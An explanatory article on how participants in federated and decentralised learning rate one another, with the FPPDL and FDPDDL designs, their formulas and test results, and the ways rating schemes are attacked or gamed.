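# Reputation systems for decentralised and federated learning: how participants rate one another, and how the ratings fail

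## How parties train a model together, and why they rate one another

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. The parties may be phones, hospitals, banks or anonymous computers on the internet. Each one trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only an update, the change training made to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Usually a central server collects and combines the updates, a step called aggregation. In decentralised learning there is no server, and the parties send updates directly to each other.

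In both arrangements, somebody has to decide how much each update should count without seeing the data behind it. A reputation system bases this decision on a score for each party that sums up its behaviour over previous rounds. In some designs a server keeps the scores, while in others every party rates the rest.

### A round with a server and a round without

The name and the standard method come from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading any of it. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the parties and sends them the current model. Each of these parties trains it further on local data and returns the result. The server takes a weighted average of what comes back, and the next round begins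 from that average. If party $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and returns the model $w_k$, and the parties in the round hold $n$ examples between them, the new model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

A party with twice the data has twice the influence. Because every party starts the round from the same model, averaging the returned models gives the same result as averaging the updates and adding that average to the old model. The common start can also make the averaged model better. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was bad if the two had started from different random parameters, but better than either model if they had started from the same ones.

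Without a server, the most popular method is gossip averaging, in which each party repeatedly mixes its model with those of its neighbours. Ozturk, Atli and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification*, tried it with six simulated sites learning to spot breast cancer in images of tissue. Each site $i$ first trains on its own images, which gives it a model $u_i$. It then swaps models with the sites in its neighbourhood $N(i)$ and computes

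$$w_i = (1-\beta)\,u_i + \frac{\beta}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} u_j$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. In a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, $\beta = 2/3$ gives each of the three models an equal third. What one site learns takes three rounds to reach the site opposite, and at any moment the six sites hold six slightly different models.

Training without a server reduced accuracy only slightly, at least when the sites had enough links. The measure was the chance that the model scores a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one, where guessing gives 0.5. In the main experiment, the server version reached 0.880 and gossip between all six sites reached 0.875. But these sites were all honest. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that plain gossip averaging fails under attack, because an average has no protection against a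 hostile input. Without a server, the parties must also find reliable partners, combine updates safely, and agree on which version of the model is current, according to Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*.

### How a rating changes the average

Jia and colleagues use one reputation score for all three jobs. For the averaging, they multiply each party's data size by its reputation $r_k$, a number between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the weights add up to one:

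$$\text{weight}_k = \frac{n_k\, r_k}{\sum_j n_j\, r_j}$$

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product in a system with a central server. A made-up example with three banks and a single parameter shows the effect. Banks A and B are honest, and bank C wants to wreck the model.

| Bank | Examples | Update | Weight by data size | Reputation | Weight with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
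| A | 500 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| B | 300 | +0.12 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| C | 200 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

With weights based on data size alone, the parameter moves by −0.014, so C reverses its direction with a fifth of the data. With reputations, it moves by +0.090. A and B alone would have moved it by about +0.108, so C still reduces the movement slightly.

All of this depends on the ratings being right. If the three reputations were equal, they would cancel out and the result would be −0.014 again. If C and some accomplices swapped the ratings of A and C, the parameter would move by −0.12, far worse than with no ratings. Participants can also lie about their data sizes. With its deserved reputation of 0.1, C could claim 2,000 examples instead of 200 and lower the result to −0.03.

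### What the ratings are for

One use of ratings is to defend against poisoning, in which participants send updates meant to damage the model. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) distinguishes attacks that lower the model's overall performance from backdoors, which plant a hidden behaviour without changing the model's other behaviour. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) cites an experiment in which two false participants were enough to make a model read a handwritten 1 as a 7.

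A free-rider sends stale or arbitrary updates, or skips the training, and still collects the finished model or the reward. Standard federated averaging does not prevent this, because every participant receives the same model at the end.

The parties with the most to offer can be reluctant to train a shared model. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of banks that want a joint model of the creditworthiness of small firms. A large bank may hold back its good data for fear that smaller banks will profit from the shared model and take some of its market. None of these banks is an attacker, and the ratings are used to measure contribution. Each party rates the others, and the paper's method uses these ratings, called "local credibility", to give bigger contributors a better model.

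### Judging a single round

Participants keep their training data private, so nobody else can inspect it to catch a bad update. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. This protects privacy, but the server then has no individual updates to rate.

When individual updates are visible, the usual first defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme inputs cannot move far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum picks one whole update, the one with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. With $n$ parties and $q$ suspected attackers, it counts the nearest $n - q - 2$ neighbours, which is six for ten parties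 and two suspected attackers.

All three rules look for the middle of the updates, which works if honest updates cluster together. They often don't, because the parties' data are non-IID, meaning that the distribution differs from party to party, as it does between two people's phones or between a city hospital and a rural one. Honest updates then point in different directions. Suppose about half the parties send +1 and the rest send −1. The true average is about zero, but with an odd number of parties the median and Krum must return +1 or −1.

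Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, spread over 20 parties with no attackers. ("Byzantine" describes a party that may send anything at all.) When every party had the same mix of digits, all the rules reached about 98% accuracy. When the mix differed, plain averaging stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%, because models trained with these robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. In another test, 5 of 25 parties copied one honest party's update, and Krum dropped to 37%. No filter can catch such copying, since the copied update is genuine. The paper proposes averaging the updates in small random groups before applying the rule. This helps the model, but a group average is of little use for rating the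 individuals in the group.

The difficulty remains. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary Krum averaged only 26 to 28% accuracy across the attacks they tested, on a ten-class image task with very uneven data. Their own rule, which checks whether an update fits the direction of past training, did well against some attacks but gave no consistent advantage when attackers trained on wrong labels or kept their updates within the spread of the honest ones. *ProDiGy* (2025) also reports that hostile updates become harder to tell from honest ones as participants' data differ more, though its rule keeps the model usable in some settings where earlier rules fail.

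### Adding a memory

Even when participants hold similar data, an attacker can push the model slightly in the same direction each round, staying within the natural noise of honest updates so that no single round looks suspicious. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that any rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, such as the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, can fail in this way. For some problems, the error stays at least on the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ however long the training runs, where $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in honest updates and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

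This is a good argument for memory, but not yet for reputations. *Learning from History* uses momentum rather than scores. Each party sends a running average of its own updates, so that the noise cancels over time and an attacker's steady push becomes easier to detect. The proof assumes that the same parties are attackers throughout. If the attackers can be different parties each round, the limit applies to every method, with or without memory.

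A reputation stores a series of verdicts, which is a cruder record than momentum. Jia and colleagues keep two counts for each party, one of good rounds and one of bad, both starting at 1. After every round they multiply both counts by 0.95 and add 1 to the count that matches the result. The reputation is the good count divided by the sum of the two. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 after one bad round, while a party with a long clean record falls only from 1.0 to 0.95. Older rounds count for less, so the total evidence levels off at about twenty rounds' worth.

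That leniency protects an honest party that has a bad round, but an attacker can also exploit it. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes on-off attacks, in which a party alternates between good and bad actions. Under the two-count rule, a party that attacks one round in ten would keep a score of about 0.9. For this reason, Younesi and colleagues make reputation slower to gain than to lose. This does not help against an attacker whose updates pass every check. Bouchiha and Blanc warn that such attackers can build up trust and then use it.

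Tracking reputation over many rounds doesn't correct biased judgements either. Bouchiha and Blanc define reputation as agreement with the consensus that a robust rule finds, which has the advantage of needing no test data. But if the rule repeatedly leaves out a hospital with unusual patients, the hospital will probably get a low reputation too.

### What a blockchain records

Without a server, the parties need somewhere else to keep the ratings, and many designs use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend by agreement so that no single computer can quietly rewrite an old entry. Anyone may join a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin, while a permissioned one admits only approved members. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning*, write that a blockchain provides a transparent record and removes the server as a single point of failure,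 but requires more communication, computing and storage. It cannot prove that a rating was true when someone recorded it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning*, have each party post a digital fingerprint of its ranking of the others and reveal the ranking later, so nobody can adjust a ranking after seeing everyone else's. This check doesn't catch a group whose members agree beforehand to rank one another highest. Li and colleagues therefore use the public score only as a hint about whom to contact, and each party's own test of a peer determines how much that peer counts.

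### How people game ratings

Parties collude when they coordinate their ratings or updates to gain influence or harm others. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru point out in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that finding groups whose members deal almost only with each other is computationally hard, and that only rules of thumb are available. Bad-mouthing means giving an honest party a false low rating. Designers must then decide how quickly a score should react to complaints, because a quick reaction means cheats are punished sooner but also makes the score easier to use against the innocent.

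In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many parties. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) observes that identities are practically free when each is just a cryptographic key. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a test with fake hospitals in which three robust rules failed once the fakes made up at least half of the participants. Another defence, which gave no weight to parties with similar update histories, withstood even a 60% majority of identical fakes. It failed when the attacker added separate random noise to each fake, because the honest hospitals were then the ones that resembled each other.

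Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. How much a party gains from it depends on bootstrapping, which sets initial ratings before there is any record to base them on. If new identities start at 0.5, a party whose rating has fallen to 0.1 gains by starting over, so Jia and colleagues bar new identities from the more sensitive jobs for 100 cycles. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) instead starts everyone at zero, which removes the gain but makes honest newcomers work their way up.

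A rating scheme therefore has to specify who rates whom and on what evidence. It also has to specify what a good rating earns, whether that is weight in the average, a better model, money or a vote, since attackers will be after this reward. The design must also determine where a newcomer starts and how large a colluding group it can withstand. Some schemes only assume an answer to this last question. Bouchiha and Blanc, for example, assume that the evaluators are honest or secure and leave collusion involving them out of scope.

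## Mutual credibility ratings on a blockchain: how FPPDL and FDPDDL work

A party's updates may be worth more to some participants than to others. What a children's hospital learns, for example, may help another children's hospital far more than a clinic for the elderly. A single reputation for each party can't reflect this, so FPPDL and FDPDDL, two designs from around 2020, give every party its own list of ratings for the others. These ratings, called local credibilities, determine how much each party takes from each of the others.

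FPPDL (fair and privacy-preserving deep learning) is the older design and the scheme behind the example of the reluctant banks. *Towards Fair and Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning with Blockchain* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version called DPPDL. *How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2022) describes the newer design, FDPDDL (fair and differentially private decentralised deep learning).

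Neither design has a server or a common model, so parties that contribute more can finish with better models. Before they train together, the parties set their first ratings by testing one another's models on artificial data. They then trade parts of their updates for points and revise the ratings after every round. Lyu and colleagues had small groups of businesses in mind, such as hospitals or banks, partly because every party sends something to every other. That takes 12 transfers a round with four parties and 2,450 with fifty.

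### Test data without real records

The first test needs examples that every party can look at, so it cannot use real patient or customer records. Each party instead trains a generator, a network that produces artificial examples resembling its own data. Both designs use a GAN (generative adversarial network). In the usual arrangement, described in *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), the generator turns random numbers into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, scores how real the image looks. The discriminator trains to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator trains to raise its images' scores. After training, the party keeps only the generator.

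Artificial examples are not automatically safe to publish. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, call the belief that they are a common and dangerous misconception, because a generator can memorise its training data and produce near-copies of real records. Both designs therefore train the GAN under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on any one record. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $O$,

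$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Lyu and colleagues trained their generators with $\epsilon = 4$ and, for handwritten digits, $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Since $e^4$ is about 55, adding one record could make a given result at most about 55 times as likely, apart from the allowance $\delta$.

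At each training step, the party protects its data by working out how each real example would change the discriminator, shrinking any change above a set size, and adding random noise before applying the changes. The generator is trained only on the discriminator's scores, so the same privacy guarantee covers everything it produces, no matter how many samples it makes.

Noise does more damage when data are scarce, and in the digit experiments most parties had only 600 images. Lyu and colleagues therefore had each party make slightly rotated and shifted copies until it had 60,000 images. For tables of personal records in FDPDDL, they repeated each record 100 times. This copying makes the privacy guarantee harder to interpret. Ponomareva and colleagues stress the importance of the privacy unit, the thing whose presence the guarantee hides. If each copy counts as a separate example, the guarantee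 hides only one of a record's 100 copies. Under the standard bound for groups of records, the $\epsilon$ for the original record could be 100 times as large. The FPPDDL and FDPDDL papers both treat the copies as extra data that allow more training within the same privacy budget, which suggests that each copy does count separately.

The samples must also be good enough for other parties to recognise, which is easier to achieve with digits than with photographs. Gong and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of twelve private generators and tested them on real images. With $\epsilon = 10$, images from a differentially private GAN led to 92.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only 30.5% on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, where guessing gives 10%. PrivImage reached 97.8% and 78.4% on the same tests. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into an image step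 by step, and it first trains on public images. Parties rating one another on anything harder than digits would probably do better with this newer kind of generator.

### The labelling test

Each party $i$ chooses a sharing level $\lambda_i$, the fraction of its information it is willing to release. A party with $|D_i|$ training examples publishes $u_i = \lambda_i |D_i|$ unlabelled artificial samples. For example, a party with 600 training images and a sharing level of 0.1 publishes 60 artificial samples.

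The other parties label these samples with the models they have trained alone, and return the labels to party $i$. Party $i$ labels the samples too, and takes the most common label for each sample as the right answer. If $m_j$ of party $j$'s labels match the majority, its score is

$$c_i^j = \frac{m_j}{u_i}$$

Party $i$ then divides each score by the sum of all its scores, so its ratings of the others add up to one. The procedure runs once for each publisher, and every party ends up with its own list.

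Suppose party A publishes 60 images of digits. B and C have decent models. D has no data and picks a digit at random for each image.

| Party | Labels that match the majority | Score | A's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54 of 60 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| C | 51 of 60 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| D | 6 of 60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Nobody in the group knows the true labels, so the test measures agreement. An honest party with unusual data may label its own kind of image correctly and still disagree with most of the others. Lyu and colleagues accept this because, they argue, the others would gain little from such a party's updates anyway. In the FDPDDL paper, "non-credible" therefore covers honest outliers as well as cheats. Their argument is weaker when, for example, only one hospital has seen many cases of a rare disease, since its updates may be the only way for the others to learn about it.

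The early version of FPPDL also warns that two parties with almost identical data can learn little from each other, so they should avoid each other's updates. But the formula doesn't ensure this, because such parties will tend to label samples the same way and so may well give each other high ratings.

A party reports another as a low contributor if its rating falls below a threshold. In FPPDL this is

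$$c_{th} = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{|C| - 1}$$

where $C$ is the set of parties still in good standing. Each party's ratings of the $|C| - 1$ others add up to one, so their average is $1/(|C|-1)$ and the threshold is two thirds of it. With four parties, the average is 0.33 and the threshold 0.22. FDPDDL uses $\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{n}$ for $n$ parties, which is 0.17 for four, or only half the average. In large groups the two rules are nearly the same.

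Lyu and colleagues found the factor of two thirds by trying different values. It has to be well below one, because somebody is always below average unless all the ratings are equal. The match rate a participant needs also depends on the other participants' rates. If B and C each match the majority on 90% of A's samples, D must match on about 51% to avoid being reported in FPPDL, and on 36% in FDPDDL. If B and C matched on only 60%, D would need a lower rate in both systems.

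The blockchain removes a party from the set $C$ only if a majority of the parties report it. The others then recalculate their ratings without it. In the example, B and C would almost certainly find D's labels as bad as A did, so three of the four parties would report D. After D is removed, A's ratings of B and C rise to 0.51 and 0.49. Requiring a majority protects a party whose data look odd to only one or two others, but it relies on most parties being honest.

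### What the points buy

The first stage also gives each party a stock of points, which the FDPDDL paper calls tokens. One point buys one number from another party's update. If the model has $|w|$ parameters, party $i$ starts with

$$p_i = \lambda_i \times |w| \times (n - 1)$$

For four parties, a model with 100,000 parameters and a sharing level of 0.1, this comes to $0.1 \times 100{,}000 \times 3 = 30{,}000$ points each. At that sharing level, a party will release at most 10,000 numbers to any one buyer, so its starting balance equals what it would earn by selling that maximum to all three other parties.

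Ratings come in when a party decides where to spend. If party $i$ has a budget of $d_i$ for the round, the amount it takes from party $j$ is

$$d_i^j = \min\left(c_i^j \times d_i,\; \lambda_j \times |\Delta w_j|\right)$$

where $|\Delta w_j|$ is the number of values in $j$'s update. The first term is $j$'s share of the budget according to $i$'s rating, and the second is the most that $j$ will release. Suppose that A, B and C rate one another at 0.38 and all rate D at 0.24, just high enough to stay in the group. With a budget of 30,000, A's purchases are as follows.

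| Seller | A's rating | Share of A's budget | Seller's limit | A takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.38 | 11,400 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.38 | 11,400 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| D | 0.24 | 7,200 | 10,000 | 7,200 |

A has 2,800 points left over. FDPDDL has an extra step that lets a party in this position buy more from sellers with values to spare. Here only D has any left, exactly 2,800. If A bought them all, it would have taken 10,000 values from each seller, and its ratings would make no difference in that round. Ratings matter most when more values are on sale than a party has points to buy.

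D's low rating also reduces its income. In FPPDL a party's budget for each round is its whole balance. If D rates the other three equally, it spends all its 30,000 points in the first round and earns only 21,600, because each of the others bought 7,200 values from it. In the second round it can buy 7,200 values from each of them. If the ratings stay the same, D's balance settles at about 23,200 points, enough for about 7,700 values from each seller. A, B and C go on taking 10,000 from one another, so D, the weak contributor, ends up with a weaker model.

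Sharing more benefits a participant only if the others offer enough values to buy. If A raised its sharing level to 0.5 while the others stayed at 0.1, it would start with 150,000 points. The other three would still offer only 30,000 values in total, so most of A's points would go unspent.

### Why every party ends with a different model

All parties start with the same parameters and train alone for ten passes through their data before they begin to trade. From then on, party $i$ changes its model in each round by adding what it has bought to its own update:

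$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij} + \Delta w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the model before the round, $\Delta w_i$ is party $i$'s own update, and $b_{ij}$ is $j$'s update with all but the purchased values set to zero. The seller supplies its largest values first.

In FPPDL and FDPDDL, a party's rating affects how many of its values a buyer takes but not the size of those values, whereas a reputation-weighted average scales down a distrusted party's whole update. The buyer takes the largest values first, so the 7,200 that A takes from D make up more than 72% of the total magnitude of the 10,000 D offers. A rating somewhat below average therefore reduces a party's influence only a little. To exclude the party completely, the others must expel it or stop buying from it.

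Each party has its own ratings and budget, so it buys a different mixture and ends up with a different model. The parties never have to agree on which model is current, and there is no shared model for a free-rider to collect at the end.

### Hidden updates in FPPDL

The parties rate one another again after each round. FPPDL and FDPDDL do this differently because they use different methods to protect the updates, which can reveal something about the data behind them.

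In FPPDL, each seller masks its values with a secret number rather than adding noise to the updates. The secret numbers are chosen so that they cancel out when all of them are added together. In a simplified example with one value per seller, all sums are modulo 100, meaning that only the last two digits count. A, B, C and D hold the secret numbers 17, 45, 60 and 78, which add up to 200, or zero modulo 100. B, C and D want to send A the values 5, 8 and 2, respectively.

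- B sends 5 + 45 = 50.
- C sends 8 + 60 = 68.
- D sends 2 + 78 = 80.

A adds the three messages to get 198, then adds its own secret number, 17, to get 215. The last two digits are 15, which is 5 + 8 + 2. A has the exact total it needs for its model but cannot tell which participant contributed which number. The real system rounds the values in the update to whole numbers, then does the same for every position with a much larger modulus.

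The masked values are stored on a blockchain that every party can read, so the seller adds two more layers of encryption. The seller encrypts the values with a fresh key, then encrypts that short key with the buyer's public key so that only the buyer can open it. This is faster than encrypting the whole list with the public key, and ordinary encrypted email works in much the same way.

Masking keeps the individual updates from outsiders and buyers alike, but it means that A cannot check whether B's update was any good. FPPDL therefore repeats the labelling test in every round. Each party sends out some of its artificial samples again, and the others label them with their current models. The new rating combines the old one with the latest result:

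$$c_i^{j\,\prime} = 0.2 \times c_i^j\,(\text{old}) + 0.8 \times c_i^{j\,\prime}\,(\text{latest})$$

The party then normalises its list and applies the threshold again, so the group can expel someone in any round.

The old rating has a weight of only 0.2, and the order of the steps reduces its influence further. It has already been normalised, so with four parties it is around 0.33, while the latest result is still an unnormalised share of matching labels, perhaps 0.9. After weighting, the old rating contributes 0.07 and the latest result 0.72, so the old rating makes up less than a tenth of the total. With fifty parties, an average old rating is 0.02 and makes up less than 1%.

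FPPDL thus has almost no memory compared with the two-count reputation of Jia and colleagues, which holds about twenty rounds of evidence. Suppose all four parties have equal ratings, and D starts to return random labels while B and C still match on 90% of A's samples. A's rating of D drops from 0.33 to 0.09 in one round, well under the threshold. An honest party's rating can fall just as far if its model has one very bad round.

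The repeated test measures the quality of a party's model, and only indirectly the quality of what it sends. A party could use a good model to label every sample while selling harmful values to the others. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### Testing each update in FDPDDL

FDPDDL protects the updates with noise instead of masks. When a party trains on its own data, it limits each example's effect and adds random noise, as it did when training its discriminator. The buyer can then decrypt each seller's values separately. Encryption still keeps outsiders from reading them in transit.

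FDPDDL has a weaker privacy guarantee than FPPDL, and its training is noisier. Each party uses $\epsilon = 4$ for its generator and $\epsilon = 2$ for its updates, for a total of 6, which raises the worst-case factor from about 55 to about 400. In FPPDL, only the artificial samples count towards the privacy budget.

In return, a buyer can measure what each seller's values did for its own model. It sets aside 20% of its training data for validation. After adding everyone's values, it measures the accuracy, $acc$, on these examples. It then takes out party $j$'s values and measures again, which gives $acc_j$. This is a leave-one-out test. The buyer forms the ratio

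$$x = \frac{acc}{acc + acc_j}$$

and turns it into a score with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-15(x - 0.5)}}$$

If $j$'s values make no difference, the two accuracies are equal, so $x$ and the score are both 0.5. Helpful values raise the score above 0.5, and harmful ones lower it below 0.5.

| Accuracy with $j$'s values | Accuracy without them | $x$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
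| 90% | 85% | 0.514 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.486 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.250 | 0.02 |

The party averages this score with the old rating to get the new one, then normalises its list as before. The old rating again counts for less in larger groups, making up about 40% of a typical new rating with four parties and about 4% with fifty.

As the table shows, the score reacts strongly when an update badly damages the model and weakly to ordinary differences. Suppose that in a group of four, A finds that B's values added five percentage points, C's changed nothing and D's subtracted five. Starting from equal ratings, A's new ratings are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31, all far above the threshold of 0.17. A party that sends values too small to matter keeps an average rating in this test, so the system relies mainly on the initial labelling test to catch free-riders.

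A saboteur faces a harsher result, though not always at once. Suppose instead that D's values cut A's accuracy from 90% to 30%, while B and C score 0.5. A's rating of D falls from 0.33 to 0.18, just above the threshold. If D does this again, the rating drops to 0.10 and A reports D. When a majority agrees, the parties expel D and remove its latest values from their models, but the values from the first bad round remain.

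The size of the validation set limits how finely a party can judge. A party with 600 images sets aside 120, so each image counts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and smaller contributions may not show up. Leave-one-out still comes closer than labelling to the idea of local credibility. The labelling test compares $j$ with the majority, no matter who publishes the samples, while leave-one-out measures whether $j$ was useful to $i$ on $i$'s own data, so two buyers can honestly reach opposite verdicts on the same seller.

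### Can parties rate updates they cannot see?

FPPDL and FDPDDL offer a choice between exact updates that are hidden and noisy updates that the buyer can test. The same trade-off arises when a server uses secure aggregation. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that each party's update can then be subtracted from the combined one only by that party. Leave-one-out therefore becomes a self-assessment, which a selfish party can inflate.

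Their alternative, the Everybody-Else score, brings back mutual evaluation indirectly. Each party reports how much the others achieved as a group. To measure this, it makes two comparisons on a test set that all parties share. It compares the full model with one that contains only its own update, and the model without its update with the model from before the round. Party A's score is based on everyone's reports except A's own. A belongs to every group that the others assess, while each other party is missing from the group it assesses, so the combined reports reflect A's contribution more than anyone else's.

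The method ranks parties correctly but understates the differences between them. In an example from the paper, three parties contribute 0, 1 and 2 to a total of 3. Their scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so the party that added nothing gets a quarter of the credit. In tests with nine parties on four image datasets, the ranking had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.95 with an approximate Shapley value, a standard but computation-heavy measure that averages what a party adds to every possible group. The correlation for leave-one-out was 0.55 to 0.82.

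A party cannot raise its own score directly, but it can lower the others' scores by under-reporting. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also assume that nobody colludes or poses as several parties. Within these limits, parties can use the score to rate hidden updates without FPPDL's labelling test.

### What the blockchain is for

In both designs, the blockchain keeps the records that a server would otherwise keep. The first block holds an opening entry for each party, with the key that others need to check its signature. In FDPDDL, the first block also records everyone's starting tokens. Later blocks record trades. A buyer posts a signed request with its public key, and the seller posts an entry that refers to that request. Once the seller's entry is on the chain, a program moves the points from buyer to seller.

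FPPDL stores the encrypted values on the blockchain. FDPDDL keeps them in public storage elsewhere and records only a hash on the chain, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. Either design can run on a permissionless blockchain such as Ethereum or a permissioned one such as Hyperledger Fabric. The permissioned type seems better suited to a small group of banks or hospitals that know one another.

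The ratings are not stored on the blockchain. Each party is supposed to keep its list private, and the others learn only whom it reports and how much it buys. However, the purchases can reveal the ratings. If A has 30,000 points, budgets all of them and buys 7,200 values from D, anyone who can read those amounts can divide 7,200 by 30,000 to get A's rating of D, which is 0.24. When a purchase reaches the seller's limit, an observer learns only the lowest value the rating could have.

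The records also help to settle disputes. In FPPDL, a party that breaks the rules of a trade forfeits a deposit. The FDPDDL paper describes a buyer who falsely denies that the seller delivered. The seller reveals the values to the other parties, who check them against the hash on the chain. If they match, a special transaction punishes the buyer. A dishonest seller faces the same punishment. An honest seller must therefore show its update to the whole group to prove delivery, although the noise still gives the underlying data some protection. The check shows only whether the seller delivered what it recorded. Worthless values can also match their hash, and a buyer who receives them can only lower the seller's rating.

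When a newcomer joins FDPDDL or a party adds data, the group reruns the first stage and records the result in a new block. When a party leaves, the others delete it from their lists. Departures are harder to handle in FPPDL because the masks cancel only if every party's mask is in the sum. If one seller's message is missing, the buyer gets a meaningless number.

The masks are also the one part of FPPDL for which the blockchain does not replace a central party. They require secret numbers that add up to zero, and Lyu and colleagues offer two ways to produce them. One is a trusted dealer who hands them out, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that no participant has to trust a third party. A dealer who conspired with A could give it B's secret number, and A could then read B's update. The other is secure multiparty computation, a joint protocol in which the parties produce the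 numbers together without learning one another's. The numbers work for only one round, so the group needs new ones before every exchange and must set up the masks again whenever it expels someone.

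## What the tests of FPPDL and FDPDDL showed, and what a colluding group can do

Lyu and colleagues tested FPPDL on simulated groups of 4, 15, 30 and 50 parties. The parties learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, or house numbers from SVHN, a harder collection of street photographs. Each party had an average of 600 digits or 1,000 house numbers. In one setting all parties were alike, in another their sharing levels varied between 0.1 and 0.5, and in a third they had different amounts of data.

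For FDPDDL, Lyu and colleagues added two datasets of personal records, with about 400 records per party. Adult, a US census dataset, is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Hospital covers diabetic patients and is used to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

The accuracy and fairness results date from around 2020, and all of them come from IID data, meaning that every party's examples were drawn at random from the same pool. This is the easiest case for a rating that rewards agreement, because no party had unusual data, such as unusual patients or handwriting.

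### How much the parties gained

Parties got much better models by training together than by training alone, especially where their own models were poor. The table shows accuracy in per cent for 50 parties with equal data and equal sharing levels. A CNN is a network built for images, and an MLP is a simpler network that takes its input as a plain list of numbers.

| Task | Alone | FPPDL | FDPDDL | Pooled data |
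|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN | 94.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| House numbers, CNN | 81.6 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| House numbers, MLP | 59.2 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Adult, MLP | 78.5 | not tested | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Hospital, MLP | 54.0 | not tested | 74.6 | 76.2 |

The last column is for a single model trained on everyone's pooled data, with no privacy protection. FPPDL came within one percentage point of it and FDPDDL within three. Both designs' figures are the best that any party reached in any round, so a typical party probably did less well. Still, Lyu and colleagues plotted each party separately for the four- and fifteen-party digit runs, and in those runs every party in FPPDL ended up with a better model than it could train alone.

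The noise that FDPDDL adds for privacy lowers accuracy more in small groups. With four parties, the MLP classified 67.7% of house numbers correctly under FDPDDL, compared with 73.7% under FPPDL and 57.9% when a party trained alone.

### What the fairness score measures

To check whether bigger contributors got better models, Lyu and colleagues measured the correlation between each party's contribution $x_i$ and its final accuracy $y_i$:

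$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{(n-1)\, s_x s_y}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are averages over the $n$ parties, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are standard deviations. A party's contribution is the accuracy of the model it trained alone. Where sharing levels differ, the measure also takes them into account. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the parties with the best models at the start also have the best models at the end. These are the scores for parties with unequal amounts of data:

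| Parties | FPPDL, digits (CNN) | FDPDDL, digits (CNN) | FPPDL, house numbers (CNN) | FDPDDL, Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

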